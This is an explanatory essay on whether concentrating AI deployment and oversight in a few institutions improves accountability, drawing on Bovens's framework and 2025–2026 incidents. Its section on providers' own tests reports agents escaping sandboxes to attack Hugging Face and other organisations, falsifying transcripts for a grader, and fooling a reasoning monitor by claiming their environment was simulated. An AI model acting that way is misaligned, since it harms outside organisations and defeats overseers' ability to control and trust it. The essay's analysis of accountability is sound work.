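# Does concentrating AI oversight or deployment in a few institutions improve accountability?

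## What does it mean to concentrate authority over AI, and how would we know whether accountability improved?

Authority over artificial intelligence (AI) takes two forms. Deployment authority is the power to decide which AI systems run, for whom and on what terms, and to switch them off. Most of it belongs to providers, the companies that run AI models on computers they own or rent and serve them to others. Oversight authority is the power to inspect, set rules for, sanction or block those who build or run AI systems, and governments hold most of it. Deployment authority becomes more concentrated when thousands of hospitals and banks stop running their own models on their own machines and instead rent from the same three companies. Oversight authority becomes more concentrated when a national law displaces the separate AI rules of fifty American states, a step lawyers call preemption.

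OpenAI used deployment authority in late 2026 when it limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to customers it had approved. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that the model had found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A regulator would be using oversight authority if it investigated how OpenAI chose those customers, or fined it for choosing badly. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models across the European Union, has such powers, for example.

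Supporters of concentration argue that having a few large institutions makes AI easier to monitor and makes it clear who must answer for harm. Critics reply that those institutions gain power that nobody can check or take back. Both sides appeal to accountability, but much of their disagreement arises because they mean different things by it.

### What counts as accountability

In everyday politics, "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution. One writer calls public services accountable when they are cheap, courteous and of high quality. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposes a definition narrow enough to check. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a ministry or company, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor, can ask questions and pass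 judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. Publishing data is useful, but it is not accountability if no particular body has the job of reading the data and asking about them. Consulting the public before a decision is participation, since accountability comes after the fact. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, because orders, budgets and laws also steer conduct without anyone having to explain anything. A provider that cuts off a customer without a hearing therefore controls that customer but has not held the customer to account. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality of institutions that behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which others can call them to account. A scrupulous company may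 have the virtue even if nobody has the means to make it answer for its conduct.

The narrow definition gives four tests. The first is whether anyone detects the conduct. Bovens requires the actor to inform the forum, but an actor with something to hide may keep quiet, so the forum also needs its own investigative powers. The second is whether the actor must explain itself to someone entitled to ask. The third is whether the actor can be sanctioned. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he counts informal ones, such as a ruined career. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

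The last test is whether anyone can reverse the decision. Bovens lists the power to block or amend a decision as one kind of consequence, but it needs its own test because punishing someone for a decision may not repair the harm. For example, a court can fine a company for publishing the trained parameters of a dangerous model, but copies already downloaded will still work.

### Answering to the centre, and the centre answering

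Bovens traces the word "accountability" to Norman England. In 1085 William I required all property holders to give a count of their possessions, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. By the early twelfth century the crown ran centralised audits and heard accounts twice a year. The relation has since almost completely reversed, and people now mostly use the word for rulers who answer to citizens.

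AI involves two kinds of accountability, and a reform can strengthen one while weakening the other. Accountability to the centre is how well a central institution can hold AI users, deployers or developers to account. Accountability of the centre is how well courts, legislatures, voters, customers or rivals can hold that institution to account. The Domesday survey, for example, greatly strengthened William the Conqueror's control over his landowners without giving them any way to audit him.

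Suppose the tenants of a block of flats use metal keys that any locksmith can copy. After several bicycle thefts, the management company installs an electronic lock that logs each entry by fob. When another bicycle disappears, the company can ask a tenant whose fob was used at three in the morning to explain why, cancel the fob if his explanation is poor, and restore it if he turns out to be innocent. The tenants have become more accountable to the company on all four tests.

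Suppose the company managing a block of flats cancels a tenant's fob during a dispute over rent. With a metal key, she would have gone in and argued later. Now she has to wait outside, and the log that could prove what happened is on the company's server. She may still get a remedy from a housing tribunal, or from neighbours who vote in another manager, but the fob system doesn't provide one. A block that introduced the fobs and the tribunal together might make both the tenants and the company more accountable.

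A large AI provider is in the middle of a chain of accountability. Bovens describes such a chain in parliamentary government, in which civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. Everyone except those at the two ends is both an actor, who answers to others, and a forum, to which others answer. An AI provider is a forum for its customers, whom it can question and exclude, and an actor before a regulator or court. Its record in one role is poor evidence of how it performs in the other.

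Judging whether accountability has improved is harder than finding out whether it exists. Bovens treats its existence as a yes-or-no question, but its adequacy as a matter of degree that depends on what one wants accountability for. He finds three purposes in the literature: to let citizens control those in office, to stop power from becoming concentrated and corrupt, and to make institutions learn from their mistakes. He suggests that the European Union's agencies do better at checking power than at giving citizens control, because judges, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office scrutinise them but their link to elected bodies is indirect. He also thinks there can be too much accountability, when relentless checking makes officials obsessed with rules.

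Simple counts cannot settle whether accountability improved. If fines double after a government merges its regulators, the new body may be catching more violations, or firms may be breaking more rules. Better evidence comes from cases in which outsiders eventually learn what happened through a disaster, an inquiry or a court ruling. They can then ask who knew, who had to explain, who faced consequences and what was put right.

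### The problem of many hands

The oldest argument for a clear centre of authority starts from what the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Bovens explains how an organisation's actions become a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A decision passes through several desks and committees. New staff take over rules whose origin nobody remembers, add a few of their own, and leave before anyone can see that those did not work.

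AI can increase the number of parties involved in a decision. One company might train a model, another host it, and a third use it to build a loan-screening product. If a bank clerk follows the product's recommendation and wrongly rejects an applicant, each party can blame the others. If one large institution has to answer for the whole chain, the applicant knows where to complain and the institution has a reason to monitor the others.

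Thompson did not draw that conclusion. He argued that the usual responses, holding the hierarchy responsible or holding the whole collective responsible, both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to hold individuals responsible for what they caused and what they chose. Bovens is more accepting of these approaches because he asks who must give an account as well as who deserves blame. He notes that treating the organisation as a single actor lets a court address it directly, without first working out which official did what. But if the person at the top takes the punishment for everyone, or every member shares it equally, the punishment no longer fits what each of them did.

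A clear centre therefore helps more with the test of explanation than with the test of fair sanction. Responsibility within the centre is also spread among many people. A provider with thousands of employees can be as hard to see into as the scattered chain it replaced, and outsiders then have to rely on its internal discipline to find out who did what.

Bovens pairs this puzzle with the problem of many eyes, in which an institution may have to account to many forums that want different information and apply different standards. Reformers who want to merge regulators often have this problem in mind. Those who prefer several regulators can answer that they provide redundancy, since one may catch what another has missed.

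### Number, jobs and money

Proposals to concentrate oversight tend to combine changes that could be made separately. For example, a government might merge four agencies that check AI in medicine, lending, transport and hiring, each with fifty inspectors, into one agency of two hundred. It might also give the new agency a second job, helping the domestic AI industry grow, and pay for a hundred more inspectors. If the agency is finding twice as many violations two years later, the minister may credit the merger, though the extra inspectors could also explain the increase.

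The minister may be right, but the extra inspectors could have produced the same result in four separate offices. Similarly, if the agency had gone easy on firms it was supposed to promote, a fall in violations found would not show that the merger was at fault. To isolate the effect of the number of institutions, we need cases where that number changed while duties and budgets stayed roughly the same, or a comparison sector that the reform left out. Both are rare, so the evidence from real mergers and splits needs careful handling.

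Each of the three also brings its own typical worry. With many regulators, firms may go forum shopping, choosing the most lenient one. A regulator that also promotes the industry is more at risk of capture, meaning it comes to serve the firms it should check. An underfunded regulator will miss things whatever its structure.

Companies vary in the same three ways. A market may have five providers or five hundred. A provider may only serve models, or it may also own the data centres, sell the applications and test its own products for safety. It may have anywhere from two people to a large team looking for misuse.

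### How concentrated frontier AI is in late 2026

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable available, and very few companies make one. On 27 October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index of model ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and those two companies held the top five places. Google's best model scored 50. In little more than a month, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then passed it with 65, as PYMNTS reported. Companies do compete for the lead, but only about three of them. Revenue is at least as concentrated. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

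Computing power is the main physical input, and Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated who uses it. Its unit is the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, with other chips converted by speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
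| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had estimated that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Their share depends on how long new chips take to come into use. If it takes one quarter, about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025; if it takes two, about 12 million were. The medians in the table add up to roughly 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger total and about half of the smaller.

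The companies that use AI computing power don't always own it. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud companies, some of which compete with them. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from its rival xAI, now SpaceXAI. More than one company can therefore have authority over how a single model is deployed. Epoch AI points out that when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines.

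The developers' share of AI computing power may rise quickly. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third annually, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Growth at that pace could not continue indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects either a slowdown or an enormous rise in chip spending before then.

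Open-weight models make it harder to say that a few institutions control AI. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them, and nobody can switch off the copies. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures their lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

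Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones also varies with the measure. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its October index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. Lee and Barry (2026) estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking and other security skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates 4 to 7 months for these skills, compared with 6 to 10 for earlier open-weight models.

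A model half a year behind the frontier can still be used for serious attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the open-weight leader in security skills, had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. Whatever authority the leading companies have over a given level of ability, they have so far held it alone for months rather than years.

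## What can a central AI provider see and stop that scattered operators cannot?

When only one company has a model with a particular ability, everyone who wants that ability has to use the company's machines. If ten thousand hospitals, banks and hobbyists rent the model, the company can see all their requests, compare them and cut off any customer it chooses. If a hospital runs a model on its own computers instead, only the hospital can see what its staff ask. Supporters of concentration count the provider's ability to see and stop misuse across customers as its clearest benefit. How much providers have noticed in practice varies a good deal.

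### What passes through the provider

Suppose a travel agency rents a model and uses it to build an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A customer asks the agent for a flight to Lisbon under £200. The agency's software sends the request and the agency's standing instructions to the provider's machines. The model replies with an action, such as searching an airline's site for certain dates. The agency's software runs the search and sends the results back to the provider so the model can choose its next step. This repeats until the model gives the instruction to pay.

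When a travel agency uses an AI model to book a flight, the airline sees only a search and a payment, and the customer sees only a ticket. The model's provider has access by default to everything that goes into and out of the model, including the customer's request, the agency's instructions, every action the model chose and every result that came back. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposals on this access. But the provider can't see what the agency's software does without the model, such as selling the customer's travel dates to an advertiser.

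Chan and colleagues propose three measures that a provider is well placed to carry out: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs that shows an AI system is involved, and perhaps which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line of text in the header of a request to a bank's computers. The provider can link the mark to a record of who is using the agent, who built it and what it has permission to do. If people complain to a regulator about an agent that runs financial scams, the regulator can look up the identifier on the transactions and ask the provider to investigate the agent or shut it down.

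A central AI provider can notice patterns that no single customer could. One agent moving money quickly between accounts may be doing an ordinary job, but thousands doing it at once could crash a market. Real-time monitoring checks activity automatically as it happens and doesn't require anyone to keep records. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools. If the provider is unsure, it can pause the agent until the user confirms the action, as banks do with suspicious payments.

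Activity logs, which record what an agent received and did, matter most for harms that build up slowly. An agent that screens job applicants might slightly favour one group without any single rejection looking wrong. The bias would appear only when someone compared hundreds of decisions, possibly from many employers, months later.

Monitoring mostly helps with detection. Identifiers and logs help with explanation, because they show whom to ask and what the agent did. Closing an account is a sanction. None of these measures gets the scam's victims their money back. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people harmed by agents may lack the power to intervene even when everyone understands what happened.

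### The case for structured access

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* for keeping models behind a provider. The argument starts from the idea that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, inspect and alter, and a tool that does useful work when it runs. A developer who publishes the file gives away both, while one who keeps it on its own servers and answers requests gives people only the use of the tool.

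Publishing only some of the information doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could generate nothing until they found substitute code online, and then they had full use of the model. A developer also can't take published information back, or stop its first recipients from passing it on. Shevlane thinks this matters because it is hard to predict a technology's effects before people use it.

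A developer that keeps control of its model can choose its customers, watch what they do, close the accounts of those who break the rules and withdraw a feature that proves dangerous. For example, OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and left sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, to be judged case by case. Shevlane adds that the developer must stop customers from getting round the rules by altering the model or training an imitation on its answers.

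Shevlane raises the objection that this centralises power in the hands of AI developers. They may make bad decisions about who gets which abilities, especially when they profit from selling access, and may not have to account for those decisions to anyone.

One reply is that developers could follow rules set by others. Shops refuse to sell alcohol to children because the law forbids it, and governments could also set standards for which AI abilities developers may offer, and to whom. Or an independent body could run a shared platform and decide who gets access to many developers' models. This reply works only where such rules or bodies exist. A company can put its model behind a login today, but it may be years before a regulator reviews how the company picks its customers.

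Shevlane also doubts that spreading the software spreads power. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how others use it. Wider access may even favour those who are already powerful. For example, making handcuffs widely available helps the police most, and an employee can't simply ask to use AI surveillance on the boss.

The freedom to use a model without permission can give people power over others, but it also protects the user. Someone whose provider has closed her account can carry on with an open-weight model while she disputes the decision, and a provider that knows this has a reason to treat her well.

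### Models that nobody runs centrally

If a fraud ring downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never receives the ring's requests, so it has nothing to monitor and no log to give the police. The ring can retrain the model to remove its safety features, and the developer cannot recall the ring's copy if the model proves dangerous.

Chan and colleagues suggest falling back on the companies that supply computing power. Running a vast number of agents takes a lot of computing power, which businesses usually rent, so a cloud company could notice a very large deployment and ask the customer to prove that it keeps logs or uses identifiers. This approach would miss small deployments. The attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 built for roughly $1,000 each would hardly stand out in a cloud company's accounts, and a model that fits on a consumer graphics chip doesn't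 need the cloud.

Banks, shops and other online services could also refuse agents that carry no identifier. However, an agent can use a bank's website as a person would, so the bank would need a way to tell the two apart. It could ask everyone for proof of identity, but that would reduce privacy for human customers too.

Chan and colleagues concede that both fallbacks have serious risks. A few companies dominate the supply of computing power, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. The suppliers might misuse what they learned or fail to protect it from attackers. A measure meant for scattered models would thus concentrate oversight in the companies that own the chips. If useful services accepted only agents from certified providers, people would have to use those providers even if they kept excessive logs or worked badly in the user's language.

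To limit these risks, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and checking only dangerous services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. They also point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free certificates for secure connections. A similar body could certify agent identifiers, so people could run their own agents and still be identifiable.

### What providers have caught

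OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Some of the most revealing evidence has come from paperwork that users asked ChatGPT to write or edit.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the same user also asked the chatbot to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from this one user's requests that Chinese law enforcement was running a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent.

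Eight months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

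KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one report, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news report about one of these events led a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

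Anyone could have seen the school event and the politician's reaction, but only OpenAI, which ran the model, could see a memo in which someone took credit for them. If the operators had written their memos with an open-weight model on an office computer, OpenAI would have had no record of them.

The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that OpenAI traced nearly 100 articles, published in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so OpenAI announced the bans about fifteen months after the first one was published.

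Anthropic has also stopped misuse only after harm was done. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One group, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, had targeted more than 20 organisations. Before Anthropic stopped it, the group had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Closing accounts can stop a group from using Claude, but it can't recover data the group has already stolen.

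Catching one group also does not stop others from copying its methods. Smith (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same methods among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies, which decide what to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable cases, not typical misuse. CNA notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or who was ultimately behind them. OpenAI also could not corroborate everything in the Russian memos, whose writers had asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for.

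Outsiders have confirmed parts of the account. A Peruvian news outlet reported on one of the school events. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* recounts how the *Washington Post* traced one Iranian article to the *Port St. Joe Star*. The *Star*'s publisher had not checked the writer's identity because the piece came through an organisation the paper had worked with for years. These reports confirm that the campaigns reached real schools and newspapers, but they don't show what share of such campaigns OpenAI finds or how often it bans innocent people.

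### Where the provider's view ends

Some customers buy access on terms that limit what the provider can see. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that some cloud companies let certain customers use language models without logging, though automated monitoring for abuse continued. Google's version kept records for 72 hours. Some business customers could also switch off safety filters. If an agent sold on these terms were found to have rejected job applicants unfairly months earlier, the provider would have no records left to examine.

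Customers have good reasons to want such terms. A company may not want a supplier to hold its trade secrets, and European data protection law restricts what anyone may keep about individuals. As agents do more for people, their logs reveal more about their users' lives. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or providers could abuse these logs, because one intermediary is easier to monitor than millions of people. They suggest collecting more data only where the risk is higher, and giving investigators identifiable records only when the investigators can show a compelling need or a third party approves.

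Misuse can also be spread over several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and the same people may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A fraudster might write a fake investment site with one company's model, translate it with another's and answer victims' messages with an open-weight model. Each provider could mistake its part for an ordinary commercial job.

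A single provider for everyone would see more of a fraudster's scheme. Providers could get much of the same benefit by sharing information, and Anthropic already passes some of its findings to authorities and other companies. But if every provider used the same list of banned customers, a person whom one company banned by mistake could lose access to all of them.

A provider that sees an attack may still attribute it to the wrong customer if the attacker used stolen credentials. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a company, stole its AI access keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An agent identifier linked to that key would have pointed investigators to the company it was stolen from.

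### What providers missed in their own tests

Providers also run AI agents themselves, and then they have only their own staff and systems to watch, not a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after examining OpenAI's records with the company's permission.

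OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. The sequence below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with two news accounts, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
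| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage | Staff rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing |
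| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July |

Some people at OpenAI therefore knew about unauthorised messages six weeks before the attack. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company, because the people who led the response in early July did not have all the warning signs or did not understand them.

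OpenAI also monitored its own tests less closely than it monitors its customers. It ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on those products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

Keeping logs did not guarantee an accurate record. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they had reached their answers. Investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also got into the systems meant to protect OpenAI. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including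 credentials for parts of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face, a separate organisation with its own systems and staff, provided redundancy that OpenAI, the central provider, lacked. It announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face investigated with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

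After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, but a mistake in the set-up had left the tests connected to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions and might never have found out without Anthropic's logs.

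Those logs were useful only once someone searched them, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January. Anthropic disclosed this fourth break-in in September, having found it while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, but after a fuller analysis it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real.

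Anthropic did not learn of every incident through its own search. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI, the British institute, had separately reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during tests in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic has since checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor based its verdict on that claim.

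## Who can hold the provider itself to account?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI held the agents, the test they had been taking and the records of what they did. It also decided who could read those records. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, first got two days at OpenAI's offices, and later invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has a separate lawsuit against OpenAI.)

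A provider has a conflict of interest even in routine cases. It writes the rules for using its models, decides whether a customer has broken them, stores the evidence and earns money from the use it polices. Suppose a marketing company that pays £2 million a year begins sending messages that may count as spam. Closing its account would cost the provider that income, while wrongly closing the account of a student who pays £15 a month would cost it almost nothing. So the provider has a reason to be lenient with the company and hasty with the student.

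Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect AI agents to extend the power that online platforms already have to make and enforce rules for their users. A social network usually deletes a post after someone has written it, and the writer can at least complain. But a provider can train its agent never to take a certain action, and the user may not find out that there was a rule.

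Providers also write their own safety rules and judge whether they have kept them. Anthropic, for example, set an early warning threshold in its policy on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" how fast Anthropic's work was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

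Without outside checks, a provider would do badly on all four tests. Outsiders would detect a fault only if it affected them, as one affected Hugging Face. The provider could explain itself in a blog post, but nobody would have the right to question it further. Its managers could discipline staff but would be unlikely to punish the company itself. The provider could reverse a mistaken ban, but nobody could require it to.

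### Models that only the company uses

A company's use of its own models is the hardest conduct to detect. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". When a company sells access to a model, customers can complain about it, researchers can test it and rivals can compare it with theirs. But outsiders have nothing to examine if the company's engineers use an unreleased model to write the training code for its successor.

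Stix and colleagues write that a company may run an internal model with fewer safeguards than the one it sells, give certain staff or other AI systems special access to it, and use it for its most valuable work, above all AI research. They worry that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might work on the next generation of models without anyone noticing, or that a company might use its internal models to gain so much economic and political power that democratic institutions could no longer check it. Competition makes both outcomes more likely, because a company that is ahead has a reason to keep its best models to itself.

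In 2025, Stix and colleagues found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. But after reviewing more than 20 American and European laws and proposals, they concluded that most could be interpreted to cover internal use, since "deploy" need not mean "release to the public". They recommended that companies set up a board to supervise internal deployment and tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do.

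By 2026 the gap between internal and public models was considerable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR provided firmer evidence, using benchmark scores to estimate that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.

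The public learned this because Anthropic gave METR access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence they had to leave out.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other companies how to speed up too, which would worsen the risk METR was warning about. The argument is reasonable, but a company could also use it to withhold evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers would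 have no way to tell.

### Company boards

A board of directors can question executives, demand documents and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board had unusual freedom to do so because a non-profit controlled the company, and the directors owed their duty to the mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, not to investors.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They told the public little more. Within days, over 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left the board.

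The board had the formal power to impose the heaviest sanction available, but the staff and Microsoft could take away the people and computers that OpenAI's value depended on. The board had also struggled to find out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. If that is right, the revolt can also be seen as a check on four directors who had put the company at risk and would not explain why. Whether or not the directors were right, no regulator, court or outside evaluator had seen what they had seen, so nobody could support their account.

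### Customers who leave

Customers cannot compel a provider to do anything, but they can stop paying, and that threat is stronger when they can easily switch. A software company that sends short requests to one model can often switch to another in an afternoon. Switching is harder for someone whose agent has handled her email, shopping and calendar for three years. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such an agent learns things about its user that she could not easily write down for a replacement. A provider can also make switching harder by designing its shopping or calendar service to work best with its own agent.

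Customers also need a reason to leave a provider, and they can't see much of the conduct that might give them one. Someone who uses Claude to plan lessons would not have noticed a security test going wrong. Many of the people AI affects aren't customers either. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening model, for example, has no say in which provider the landlord uses.

Kapoor and colleagues want to make it easier for users to leave a provider. They propose agents that work only for the user, run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, and follow common technical standards so that they can deal with any service. They also want public access to computing power and to models that the platforms do not own. The drawback is losing the monitoring that makes central providers attractive.

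### Courts

A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath. It can also award damages or order the company to stop the conduct at issue. The company cannot choose the judge or limit the court's inquiry to six days.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case gets as far as the exchange of evidence, California's lawyers could see records that OpenAI has not published.

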